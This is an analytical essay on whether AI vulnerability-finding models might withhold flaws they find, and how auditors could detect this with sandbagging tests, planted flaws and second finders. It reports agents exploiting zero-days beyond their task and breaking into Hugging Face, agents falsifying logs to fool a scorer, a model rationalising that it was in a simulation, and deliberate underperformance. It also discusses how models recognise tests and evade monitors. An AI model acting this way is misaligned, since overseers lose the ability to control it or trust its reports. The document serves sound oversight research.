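In a 2025 review, Guo and colleagues expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, but thought a coordinated effort could eventually reverse this. One obstacle is the time it takes to install fixes, which they put at an average of 471 days for hospital systems. They found no specific work on using AI to speed up that step. Models have become much better at finding flaws since then, so the review is out of date about what they can find. But finding more flaws gives hospitals more patches to install without helping them install any faster, and attackers can use each published patch to learn where to look.

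A flaw that an AI system finds today might still be unpatched in some hospitals more than a year from now. Such delays add urgency to an objection that Buterin takes seriously. People in AI safety told him that defensive technology would be fine if we had half a century, but that we may have only a few years before AI systems become extremely powerful.

Some equipment will never get a fix. Schneier and Raghavan think defenders will probably benefit eventually, especially with phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update. They are more worried about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, and say there may be a few years of constant hacks. If nobody can update a factory controller, even a proven flaw can't be patched, and knowledge of it stays dangerous for as long as the machine is in use. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting such equipment behind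 a strict firewall, which doesn't depend on having found every flaw.

Even where patches exist, they may not help everyone. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that small organisations, local governments and open-source maintainers may lack the tools or staff to benefit. Defences could improve greatly on average and still leave attackers with many weak targets.

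A developer might try to give defenders an advantage by letting them use its best model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but the advantage seems to last only a limited time. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, had comparable abilities. Aisle also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. A flaw is easier to find once you know it exists, so Aisle's result doesn't show that the smaller models would have found everything unaided, but it does suggest that attackers won't need Mythos for long.

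Even when an AI system's reports are easy to check, someone has to contain the system itself, a problem the table leaves out. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need AI systems that can attack, since otherwise they can't predict how attacks will happen. They would confine these systems to audited cyber ranges, which are closed practice networks, and use the findings to train separate systems that can only defend. Confinement matters because the skills that make a model good at finding flaws might also help it break out. CNAS considers misalignment most dangerous in models with strong cyber skills or a role in AI research. A model with strong cyber skills could copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer change it or shut it down.

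I think the argument that bug-finding needs little trust applies more narrowly than its supporters claim. It holds when the system is contained and proves the bugs it reports, the code is unreleased or users can update it quickly, and nobody treats a lack of reported bugs as evidence that the code is safe. Much of the world's software doesn't meet these conditions.

### A thousand patches a year

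The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 patches a year for a large company. The company's checks catch 90% of betrayals, each one they miss does $10 million of harm, and the company will tolerate an expected loss of $1 million a year. How often could the system betray the company before the expected loss exceeds that limit?

If every patch were a betrayal, 100 of the 1,000 would get through and the loss would be $1 billion. The company can tolerate a thousandth of that, so the system may betray it in at most 1 patch in 1,000:

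```
1,000 patches × 1/1,000 betrayed × 10% missed × $10 million = $1 million
```

With checks that catch 99%, the tolerable rate rises to 1 in 100:

```
1,000 patches × 1/100 betrayed × 1% missed × $10 million = $1 million
```

The system could now betray the company ten times as often without costing it any more, so improving the checks often makes more sense than arguing about the model's character. A looser limit is also easier to establish. To be 95% confident that the betrayal rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 patches in a row without a betrayal, which is three years' work. For a limit of 1 in 100, it would need about 300. In both cases, somebody would have to know that those patches were honest and that the system would keep behaving the same way.

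In this example, an expected loss of $1 million a year means a $10 million disaster about once in ten years, not a $1 million bill every year.

### One betrayal in the right place

All of this assumes the betrayals occur at random. That is reasonable for mistakes, but a system that betrays its users on purpose can choose where to do it.

Suppose 999 of the patches could each do about $5 million of harm. The last one goes into an encryption library that the company's whole business relies on, and it could do $5 billion. The average is still about $10 million. If the system betrays the company on one patch a year, the rate of betrayal is 1 in 1,000 whichever patch it chooses. If it chooses at random, the expected loss is still about $1 million. If it waits for the encryption library, the expected loss is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million.

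The expected loss could be even higher, because the 90% is also an average. The checks might catch every betrayal in 900 of the patches and none in the other 100, which change code that the tests barely cover. If the encryption patch is one of those 100 and the system correctly predicts this, the checks don't protect the patch that matters most, and the expected loss is the full $5 billion, 5,000 times what the company thought it had accepted.

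A real model wouldn't know all this perfectly. Mythos, for example, rated almost a third of its confirmed serious findings too highly. But a model could make such mistakes and still do much better than chance. CNAS also warns that a more capable model makes fewer ordinary mistakes but may pursue a wrong aim more effectively. Better average results could therefore hide a growing danger.

The company should work out the limit separately for the patches that could do the most damage. If it accepts an expected loss of $1 million on the encryption patch alone, and its checks actually catch 99% of betrayals on that patch, the chance that the system betrays it there must be no more than 1 in 50. If the checks catch only 90%, the chance must be no more than 1 in 500. The company can learn very little about whether the system meets either limit from a good record on a thousand minor patches.

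### Employees who could do the same damage

Organisations already give people access that would let them cause enormous harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, recommends that the US government treat AI models in sensitive jobs similarly. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and other misaligned behaviour.

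An insider, in this account, has authorised access to something important and can use it to do damage, on purpose or by accident. One example is Terry Childs, a network engineer who had legitimate control of San Francisco's fibre-optic network and then denied the city control over parts of it. A model that searches for vulnerabilities fits the description well, because it can read the code and may know the weak points better than any employee. The memorandum cites press reports that the US National Security Agency already uses limited-release models, mainly to scan for exploitable vulnerabilities.

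Governments judge applicants for security clearances against common guidelines, keep vetting them afterwards and monitor what users do on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar measures for AI models. Testers would try to provoke a model into misusing its access in a setting like the one where it will work. Monitoring would continue after deployment, so that someone could block and report a harmful action quickly. Further controls would limit the damage from a model that got past both. In the terms of the example, the tests are meant to lower the rate of betrayal, monitoring catches more of the betrayals, and the further controls reduce the harm.

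Most of the government's rules on insiders refer to a "person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models at all. Pistillo and colleagues want a programme that defines which behaviour disqualifies a model and how to withdraw its access. This would be a real improvement for patches, because a company that catches a suspicious patch, corrects it and carries on gives the system another try. A system with a 10% chance of getting through each time will probably succeed within seven attempts. The hard part is deciding whether a patch is suspicious or just bad, since the two can look the same.

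The memorandum goes too far when it calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Its evidence of sabotage and deception comes largely from artificial tests, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not behave that way in real use. AI models and people also differ in ways that matter for the choice of safeguards.

In some ways, an AI system is easier to check than an employee. An employer can't put an applicant through ten thousand staged temptations or record every step of an employee's work, but it can do both with a model. But the model may recognise that a test is staged. CNAS reports that in some tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed signs more than 80% of the time of knowing that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the model before it. Vetting people has a similar weakness. Robert Hanssen,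 a senior FBI official, hid for decades that he was passing secrets to a foreign state.

Twenty copies of one model may all have the same hidden aim or backdoor, so a copy that reviews another's patch might approve the same harmful change it would have made itself. If one of a company's twenty engineers is disloyal, by contrast, the other nineteen can review that engineer's work. CNAS recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can check another. This is especially useful when a model reports that code has no vulnerabilities, because the only available check is a second search. It works only if the second model can find what the first left out and doesn't share its faults.

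## Withholding a vulnerability that the model has found

Suppose a maintainer asks a model to check OpenSSL's message-reading code, and the report that comes back doesn't mention the unchecked copy. The model has withheld the vulnerability if three things are true:

- It recognised the flaw.
- It could have reported it. Someone had asked for flaws like this one, and the model still had the time and the means to name it.
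- It chose not to.

The maintainer sees only the report, and several more ordinary events would leave the flaw missing from it or easy to overlook.

| What happened instead | Why it isn't withholding | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed the flaw | It never recognised it | Its notes say nothing about the copy |
| The model ran out of time or money | It had no chance to report the flaw | The log stops before the end of the task |
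| A later step discarded the finding as a duplicate | The model did report it | The model's raw output names the flaw |
| The model refused under rules against misuse | It declined openly | Its answer contains the refusal |
| The model rated the flaw too low | It did report it | The flaw is far down the list |

The harness around the model can cause such a gap by itself. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined 12 open-source harnesses and found 13 points at which they can drop a real flaw before or after the model sees it. One harness, in a fallback mode, fetches only the first 100 changed files. When a fixed flaw comes back, another harness merges it into the old record, which says "fixed", and so leaves it out of the report. Three treat any model answer that isn't in an exact format as "no vulnerability". Six of the harnesses dropped the same test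 file before their models saw its code, and five of those gave no notice.

Evron, who maintains two of the harnesses, doesn't estimate how often these losses happen in practice, but they are a good reason to read a model's raw output before concluding that it withheld a vulnerability. Someone who knows a harness's rules could also use them to hide a flaw in code they contribute, in which case the model wouldn't have withheld the flaw because it never saw it.

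Refusals are usually easy to spot. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, wanted AI help to investigate an attack on the company. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish the staff from attackers, so the staff ran a freely downloadable model on their own hardware instead.

An unannounced refusal is harder to classify. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that training a model out of open refusals may teach it to underperform quietly. Such a model might find a flaw that is easy to exploit, judge it too dangerous to disclose and return a report that looks complete without it. This omission meets all three parts of the definition, even though the model is following a rule meant to prevent harm.

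Rating a serious vulnerability as minor can do almost as much damage as not reporting it. When Anthropic scanned open-source projects, the published checks covered only findings that the model had rated high or critical. If the model had deliberately rated a serious flaw as minor, the flaw would have been among the reported findings, but quite possibly nobody would have looked at it.

### Deciding what the model knew

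A model might expect trouble in a certain function and stop reading before it gets there. If it has no particular flaw in mind, it has searched badly on purpose but hasn't withheld a flaw. But if it already suspects that a copy lacks a length check, and avoids the code that would confirm or rule this out, it is withholding a candidate finding. "Recognised" should therefore include any suspicion strong enough that an honest finder would have mentioned it.

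It is harder to judge a model that talks itself out of a finding. Anthropic saw something similar when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

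Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the original evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

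A model could treat the OpenSSL code the same way and decide, on little evidence, that some other function must check the length. Its notes would then contain an innocent explanation. Anthropic's comparison suggests testing that explanation by showing the same code to fresh copies of the model and counting how many report a flaw. If nearly all do, the explanation looks like an excuse, although it could still be an honest mistake.

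Asking the model is less reliable. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it might have caused harm, and admitted it more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic at first reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The company later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed.

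### The nearest known case

There is no publicly known case of a model knowingly leaving out a real vulnerability when asked to find them. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a model that successfully withholds a vulnerability looks like one that missed it. In the nearest known case, OpenAI's agents (models that work through a task on their own, using tools) found several real vulnerabilities and used them without telling the company.

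In June 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software. The agents worked in a closed environment and got software packages through Artifactory, a service made by JFrog. On 26 June they found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory that let them turn an ordinary login into an administrator's, according to OpenAI's technical report. Over the next week they used this access to run their own commands and shared what they learned on a message board that agents had improvised inside the service.

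A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI discovered how far the agents had got only after the agents overloaded Artifactory and took it down on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same account. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July, ten days after the agents found it. Two days later, agents began using another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and from there they broke into Hugging Face.

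The agents clearly recognised these flaws and told one another about them. But OpenAI had asked them to exploit software, and nobody had asked them to report problems in the test environment, so the case doesn't meet the definition. It does show that a large group of agents can know about a zero-day for days while the people running them do not.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the later attack on Hugging Face. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents knew this was outside their task. Many had received impossible exercises by mistake, and they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked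 so that they could fool it.

At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though as far as METR could tell these were all small trials. In every case METR saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the scorer and never mentioned deceiving people. But an investigator relies on those same records to tell whether a model withheld a vulnerability or missed it, so they should be kept somewhere the model can't change them.

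### What a model would gain and what it would need

A misaligned model might withhold a vulnerability to keep a way into other people's systems. CNAS warns that models might store passwords or set up lasting access to outside systems, without doing immediate harm, so that they can act later. An unreported vulnerability would serve the same purpose and leave no trace on those systems.

A model might also withhold a vulnerability to protect another model that was using it. Anthropic has published case studies of models that acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model. The failures it lists include hiding a code change.

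A model could withhold a vulnerability without any motive of its own if someone had tampered with it. A criminal group or spy agency that did so could choose which flaw the model leaves out of its report, then attack whoever relied on that report.

Keeping a flaw for later is a gamble, though. For one thing, the model's aim has to be stable, because a single honest report is enough to spoil the plan. Suppose a company runs a model over the same code 20 times, and the model reports the flaw it "wants" to hide in just 5% of runs. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the runs are independent.) The chance that at least one run gives the flaw away is:

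```
1 − 0.95^20 = 64%
```

Copies of one model may share such an aim, but there is little evidence that models have lasting aims. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, and no attempt to hide evidence. METR saw agents risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which goes beyond seeking a good score. But those agents were trying to beat a test that was running that week, a much shorter-term aim than keeping a vulnerability to use the next year.

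The model also needs information about the flaw when it has a chance to exploit it. A model that keeps no memory between tasks can get this information from notes it left earlier. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model came across key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI could have prevented this by clearing the storage.

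A withheld flaw in public source code remains there, however, and a model that found it once can probably find it again. Doing so takes time and computing power, and if the source code is secret, the model may never have access to it again. In either case, to exploit the flaw, the model must also be running somewhere from which it can reach a vulnerable machine.

Finally, withholding a flaw works only if nobody else finds and fixes it first. Another model can often find the same flaw, and people find the same flaws independently too, as happened with OpenSSL's PKCS#12 code. A model could improve its chances by withholding only obscure flaws, if it can tell which flaws are obscure. If someone else does report the flaw, the model will probably just appear to have missed it.

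An outsider who has compromised the model can meet these conditions much more easily, because they supply the aim, remember where the flaw is and may need it for only a few days. For now, a compromised model seems more likely to withhold a vulnerability than a model with a long-term plan of its own. But the same incidents also show that models can do things their developers didn't foresee. Anthropic says its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

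### Can models hold back, and can anyone tell?

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, usually on a test. A model that withholds vulnerabilities it has found is sandbagging, so experiments on sandbagging are the closest available evidence about such withholding.

Early demonstrations, from 2024, showed that models could deliberately underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which researchers told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. In another, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It did worse than it had without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to. Neither result shows that a model would hold back unprompted,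 because the first model was following an instruction and the second got both its goal and its reason to fail from the prompt.

Developers have since looked for deception in more ordinary work. According to CNAS, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the safety report published with a model) describes tests on conversations typical of real use. The model sometimes made claims that its own reasoning contradicted, such as saying it had done something it hadn't. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model occasionally changed tests to make a coding task look successful. Both of these 2025 models exaggerated what they had achieved. A tendency to exaggerate achievements may not imply a tendency to hide them, as a model does when it withholds a vulnerability.

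Anthropic has also turned the Mythos 5 incident into a test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The test measures recklessness rather than withholding, since a reckless model may still be open about what it finds.

An outsider can make a model overlook flaws, at least on a small scale. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that a small model flagged 89% of marked vulnerabilities in 18 files before researchers tampered with it, and 39% afterward. The tampered model also rarely managed to repeat the marked passages when asked, which suggests that it had stopped taking in the text. If so, strictly speaking, the model missed the flaws, and whoever tampered with it chose to hide them.

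Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether investigators could catch a model that was holding back. One team prepared five models, and another tried to work out which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models did their best work only when the prompt contained a secret password, which let the first team prove that these models were capable of more. The other three were honest, but two of them had strange habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, that were likely to attract suspicion.

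The tasks included reasoning problems, programming, science questions and hacking exercises. The table gives the investigators' confidence that each model was sandbagging, before and after they were allowed to train the models.

| Model | What it really did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
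| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They got one model out of five right. They suspected every honest model and concluded that only Cedar, a sandbagger, was fit to deploy. After another 80 hours, with training allowed, they had caught Cedar and cleared Maple but changed their minds about Oak, which they had previously got right. Their final score was two out of five, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Their stated confidence that each model was sandbagging is probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% to catch a sandbagger and 50% or less to clear an honest model.

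The investigators exposed Cedar by training it repeatedly on one correct solution to a task and then measuring how much it improved. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's success rate rose by 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13, so we can't infer from the size of the improvement how much the model was hiding. Honest models sometimes improved too, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

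The study involved one team of investigators and only a few models, and both final sandbagging models were derived from Llama 3.3. The first team had also trained them directly to sandbag. A model that decided for itself to hold back might write its plan in its reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. But such monitors can be fooled too. Anthropic found that its own would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation persuaded the monitor as well.

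Oak is the closest of the five to a model that withholds vulnerabilities, and the investigators ultimately failed to catch it. The training that would have caught it needs an example of a correct answer, which nobody has for an unknown flaw. A company could train on known flaws instead, and that might work on a model that holds back on vulnerabilities in general. It would probably be much less effective against a model that reports nearly everything and withholds only a few flaws that it selects. In the study, training on one task helped expose a model that held back broadly but didn't work on one that held back selectively.

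## Testing for withholding with planted vulnerabilities

DARPA's organisers planted flaws in code to measure how well AI systems could find them. Auditors could use the same method to check whether a model reports everything it finds.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to check the code that reads its customers' encrypted messages, and an auditor wants to know whether the system leaves anything out.

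The auditor first chooses code that resembles the system's normal work, since a good result on an image library is weak evidence about encryption code. The bank's own private code is a better choice than famous code such as OpenSSL, whose source has been public for decades. A model may have memorized OpenSSL well enough to detect a missing line.

Next, the auditor plants the flaws, often by removing a safety check. For example, deleting the length check that OpenSSL added in January 2026 would bring back the old overflow. Each planted flaw needs a proof of vulnerability that triggers it in the altered code and does nothing in the original, since otherwise the proof may be triggering some other fault. The altered code should also pass its usual tests, because a flaw that breaks everyday use is too easy to find.

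The system then does its usual job, with the same instructions and budget, without being told about the planted flaws. The auditor removes the version history and any access to the original code, because comparing the two versions would reveal every planted flaw in seconds.

An auditor who reads only the final reports might blame the model for omitting flaws that it found but the surrounding software discarded. Zhang and colleagues describe five separate overflows in one function of shadowsocks, a program for getting round internet censorship. The overflows differed only in their line numbers, and some systems in the AI Cyber Challenge failed to tell them apart. A flaw in another program, systemd, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each proof once discarded valid proofs.

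The last step is to find out whether the system could have found the flaw it didn't report. The auditor can show a fresh copy of the model just the function that contains the flaw and ask for a proof. If the copy still fails, the system probably missed the flaw rather than withheld it. A success is harder to interpret, since pointing to the right function makes the flaw much easier to find.

A fairer comparison needs a second set of runs, identical except for whatever might make the model hold back. If the auditor suspects that a model withholds vulnerabilities in one supplier's software, half of the runs could name that supplier in the code and the other half a competitor. A clear drop in recall for the first supplier would be hard to explain as a lack of ability, but the test works only if the auditor has guessed the motive correctly.

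*SWE-Test* (2026) measures part of a model's ability to find vulnerabilities without planting any. It picks a branch deep inside a real program, asks the model for an input that reaches it, and runs the program to check the answer. A model that reaches such branches easily but rarely reports flaws there is worth testing further for withholding.

### From radar screens to fuzzers

The idea of planting errors comes from air defence. SAGE, an American radar system of the Cold War, used false targets to keep its operators alert, and in 1970 Gerald Weinberg suggested planting errors in programs to cure programmers of overconfidence. Harlan Mills of IBM turned this into a measurement in a 1972 report, according to *Software Quality*. One member of a team plants a known number of errors, and the others find as many errors as they can, planted or real. The share of planted errors they find then gives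 an estimate of how many real ones there were:

```
real errors present ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found
```

If the testers find 24 of 30 planted errors (80%) and 40 real ones, the program had about 50 real errors, and about 10 are left. The US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center (1977) also studied such estimates.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. But according to lecture slides from Colorado State University, there is no such thing as an average fault, and the faults left after testing are the harder ones. If the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, the calculation overestimates the testers' recall, and more than 10 errors remain.

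LAVA, introduced in 2016, automated the planting of vulnerabilities so that researchers could compare fuzzers. It runs a program on a sample input and looks for input bytes that hardly affect what the program does. It then adds code that stores those bytes and later corrupts memory if they match a chosen number. A random guess has about a one in four billion chance of matching a 32-bit number, but LAVA also supplies an input that triggers each flaw, so anyone can confirm the flaw exists. Pewny and Holz's *EvilCoder* (2020) instead turns existing sound code into vulnerable code.

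These flaws were a poor guide to real ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets with planted flaws, using more than 80 years of processor time. In one set of 24-hour trials, a popular fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 planted flaws. When given a list of the constants in each program, it found 655, because the list contained many of the numbers that LAVA's code checked for.

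The same programs contained at least 50 publicly reported natural flaws, and the fuzzers found none of them. The comparison was partly unfair because most of these flaws needed a sanitizer to show up, and the 17 in tcpdump needed command-line options that nobody had switched on. But the planted flaws were also easier to reach. In three programs that Bundt and colleagues examined closely, 172 of the 204 planted flaws were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers usually reached within an hour.

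*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that LAVA's creators themselves wanted to make the flaws it plants more like real ones. Magma, another benchmark for fuzzers, avoids the problem by putting real, previously fixed flaws back into newer versions of programs. People have to do this by hand, and Bundt and colleagues note that such collections are still fairly small.

How a planted flaw looks in the source code makes no difference when testing a fuzzer, but it does when testing a language model, which reads the code. The code LAVA inserts calls functions named "lava_set" and "lava_get", so a model would hardly need to search for the flaws. An audit for withholding therefore needs flaws that a model would take for honest mistakes.

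### Making the flaws look natural

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge modelled their handwritten flaws on old, published ones, which kept them realistic. They also used a few real zero-days discovered while they were preparing the tasks.

Even so, clues to the planted flaws remained. According to Zhang and colleagues, some were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and a system only had to delete them. In the tasks based on recent changes, those with a planted flaw altered between 163 and 1,407 lines, while those without one altered between 3,200 and more than a million, so a system could have told them apart by length. This did little harm in a competition, where every system was trying to find as much as possible. In an audit for withholding, a model could have used the difference to recognise when it was being tested and report flaws it would otherwise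 have withheld.

Language models can now plant flaws in much larger numbers. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used models to alter 80 open-source C and C++ projects, usually by weakening an existing check. It accepted a flaw only if the altered program still passed all its tests and a proof of concept triggered the flaw in the altered version but not in the original.

The models made 16,172 attempts to plant a flaw and produced 1,034 valid ones, about one for every sixteen attempts. In its simplest form, one of the two methods produced code that compiled and passed the tests 68% of the time, but none of that code contained a flaw that anyone could trigger. An auditor who doesn't check that each planted flaw can be triggered could therefore wrongly accuse an honest model of withholding vulnerabilities.

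Lbath and colleagues compared the functions their planted flaws changed with those that real fixes change. By their measure, the planted flaws differed from one collection of real flaws by 0.165, less than the 0.190 between two collections of real ones. This is encouraging evidence about how widely the edits spread through the code, but the study didn't test whether a model reading a planted flaw would take it for an accident.

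A different model from the one under audit should plant the flaws. If a copy planted them, the audited model might recognise its own style of mistake, or the copy might avoid planting the kind of flaw it would leave unreported.

### How many planted flaws are enough?

Suppose the system reports every planted flaw. If it normally missed a share *m* of flaws like these, its chance of reporting all *n* of them would be (1 − *m*) multiplied by itself *n* times. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any miss rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is:

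```
upper bound on miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

The bound is 9.5% for 30 planted flaws and about 1% for 300. To lower it to 0.2%, the auditor would need about 1,500 planted flaws with no misses.

No existing finder is that good. Atlantis, the best system in the AI Cyber Challenge, found 43 of 63 planted flaws. When a finder makes honest mistakes, the auditor needs far more data to tell them apart from deliberate omissions.

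Suppose a model finds 80% of the planted flaws but withholds 5% of those it finds. Its recall falls to 76%. The auditor compares two sets of runs, called arms, one in which the model has no reason to withhold flaws and one in which it might. The auditor needs about 1,700 planted flaws in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The table gives the number needed for other rates of withholding.

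| Share of its findings the model withholds | Recall | Planted flaws needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20 |
| 25% | 60% | 80 |
| 10% | 72% | 440 |
| 5% | 76% | 1,700 |
| 1% | 79.2% | 40,000 |

An audit of ordinary size can catch a model that withholds 25% of the vulnerabilities it finds. Catching a model that withholds 5% takes 3,400 flaws across the two arms of the audit, more than three times as many as Lbath and colleagues produced from 80 projects. Catching a model that withholds 1% isn't feasible.

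The auditor can save a lot of work by using the same flaws in both arms. If the model's honest results never varied from run to run, about 200 flaws would be enough to detect 5% withholding, because any flaw reported in one arm but not the other would indicate withholding. Real models' results vary, so the number needed is between 200 and 1,700. Variety among the flaws also matters, because five nearly identical overflows in one function give the auditor little more information than one.

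### Two finders and the flaws that neither reports

Auditors can also estimate how many flaws are missing without planting any, by running two finders on the same code. Say the first finds 60 flaws and the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second finder found 30 of the first one's 60, so its recall seems to be about 50%. If so, its own 50 flaws are about half of all those present:

```
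60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100
```

The two lists contain 80 different flaws, so about 20 are still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in the next catch.

The method works only if the finders are independent, meaning that a flaw the first one finds is no more likely than any other to be on the second one's list. It also requires every flaw to be equally easy to find, according to GeeksforGeeks' *Mills' Error Seeding Model*. Two copies of one model are far from independent, because they find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. If each copy reports 60 flaws and 58 are on both lists, the estimate is 62, even if the code contains 100. If both copies withhold the same ten flaws, those ten don't affect the calculation, and the auditor concludes that almost nothing is missing.

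Even differently trained models can fail on the same tasks. Lbath and colleagues trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 model on examples from two different teachers and gave both the same 150 patching tasks. From the percentages they report, one version solved 97 tasks, the other solved 109, and 83 of these were solved by both. From these counts, the two-finder formula estimates that there were 127 tasks, when there were 150. Both versions failed on 27 tasks, almost twice the 14 or so expected if their failures had been independent. The figures are only an illustration, because the tasks involved patching rather than finding vulnerabilities and both versions started as the same model. But they show that when two finders have the same weaknesses, the estimate is too low and the code appears to have fewer vulnerabilities than it does.

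A second finder that works differently is more useful. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses no leading AI model in its search. It applies fixed rules to find risky patterns in code and places where programmers failed to repeat an old security fix they had made in similar code. A small, freely available model then ranks the candidates for a reviewer. Running on three desktop machines, the system searched more than 4,000 projects, and its users confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws.

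It isn't a strong finder. In a test on 75 published flaws, it put the right function among the top 25 candidates in its project only 21% of the time. But a weak finder can still catch a model that withholds often. If a model withholds ten flaws, and the second finder has an independent 21% chance of pointing to each, the chance that it points to at least one is:

```
1 − 0.79^10 = 91%
```

For a single withheld flaw, the chance is just 21%. It could be much lower if the model knows how the second finder works and withholds only flaws that don't match the finder's rules.

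The candidates still need to be confirmed, and De Wachter and colleagues used both people and stronger coding agents for this. If the audited model confirmed them, it could dismiss a flaw it had withheld. When only the second finder reports a flaw, the first may have missed it rather than withheld it. A model with 80% recall misses one flaw in five even when it withholds nothing, so the auditor should expect many such cases and treat each as a reason to test the model again on that code.

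### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises an audit can report everything during it and withhold flaws afterwards. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real work, then asked each model questions such as whether a conversation served a practical purpose or was an assessment.

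Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real work, so guessing would score 50% and a perfect model would score 100%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model beat the older ones. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 83% overall and 95% on tasks where the model used tools. The two studies used different transcripts, so these results don't show that models have become worse at recognizing tests.

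Some models also bring up the possibility of being tested without prompting. In one set of deception experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model often understood exactly what such tests were for.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, but a model that hides what it knows about vulnerabilities might also hide what it knows about tests. They also scored models on whole conversations, many of them short exam questions, and didn't check whether a model could recognise a planted flaw in a large body of ordinary code, which may be much harder.

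The models also often mistook real work for tests. In one part of the study, six models judged transcripts of real coding work, and about half of their answers labeled it a test. This helps the auditor, because a model trying to avoid being caught would have to report the flaws it found whenever it suspected a test, which would include much of its real work.

Auditors can try to make tests hard for the system to distinguish from its ordinary work. They could plant flaws in a random sample of the code it checks every week, and make harmless changes in many other places so that an unexpected edit doesn't give away a test. Developers who can see a model's internal activity could also try changing the activity linked to recognising tests. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers did this and the model's behaviour changed too. A customer who only rents the model can't change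 its internal activity.

### A model that withholds only the best flaws

A model that withholds cleverly would report nearly everything it finds. In an audit with 300 planted flaws, a model that can find 80% of them should miss about 60, and chance alone will often move that number up or down by seven. If the model also withholds 1% of what it finds, it leaves out two or three more, which is too few to detect from the total number of missing flaws.

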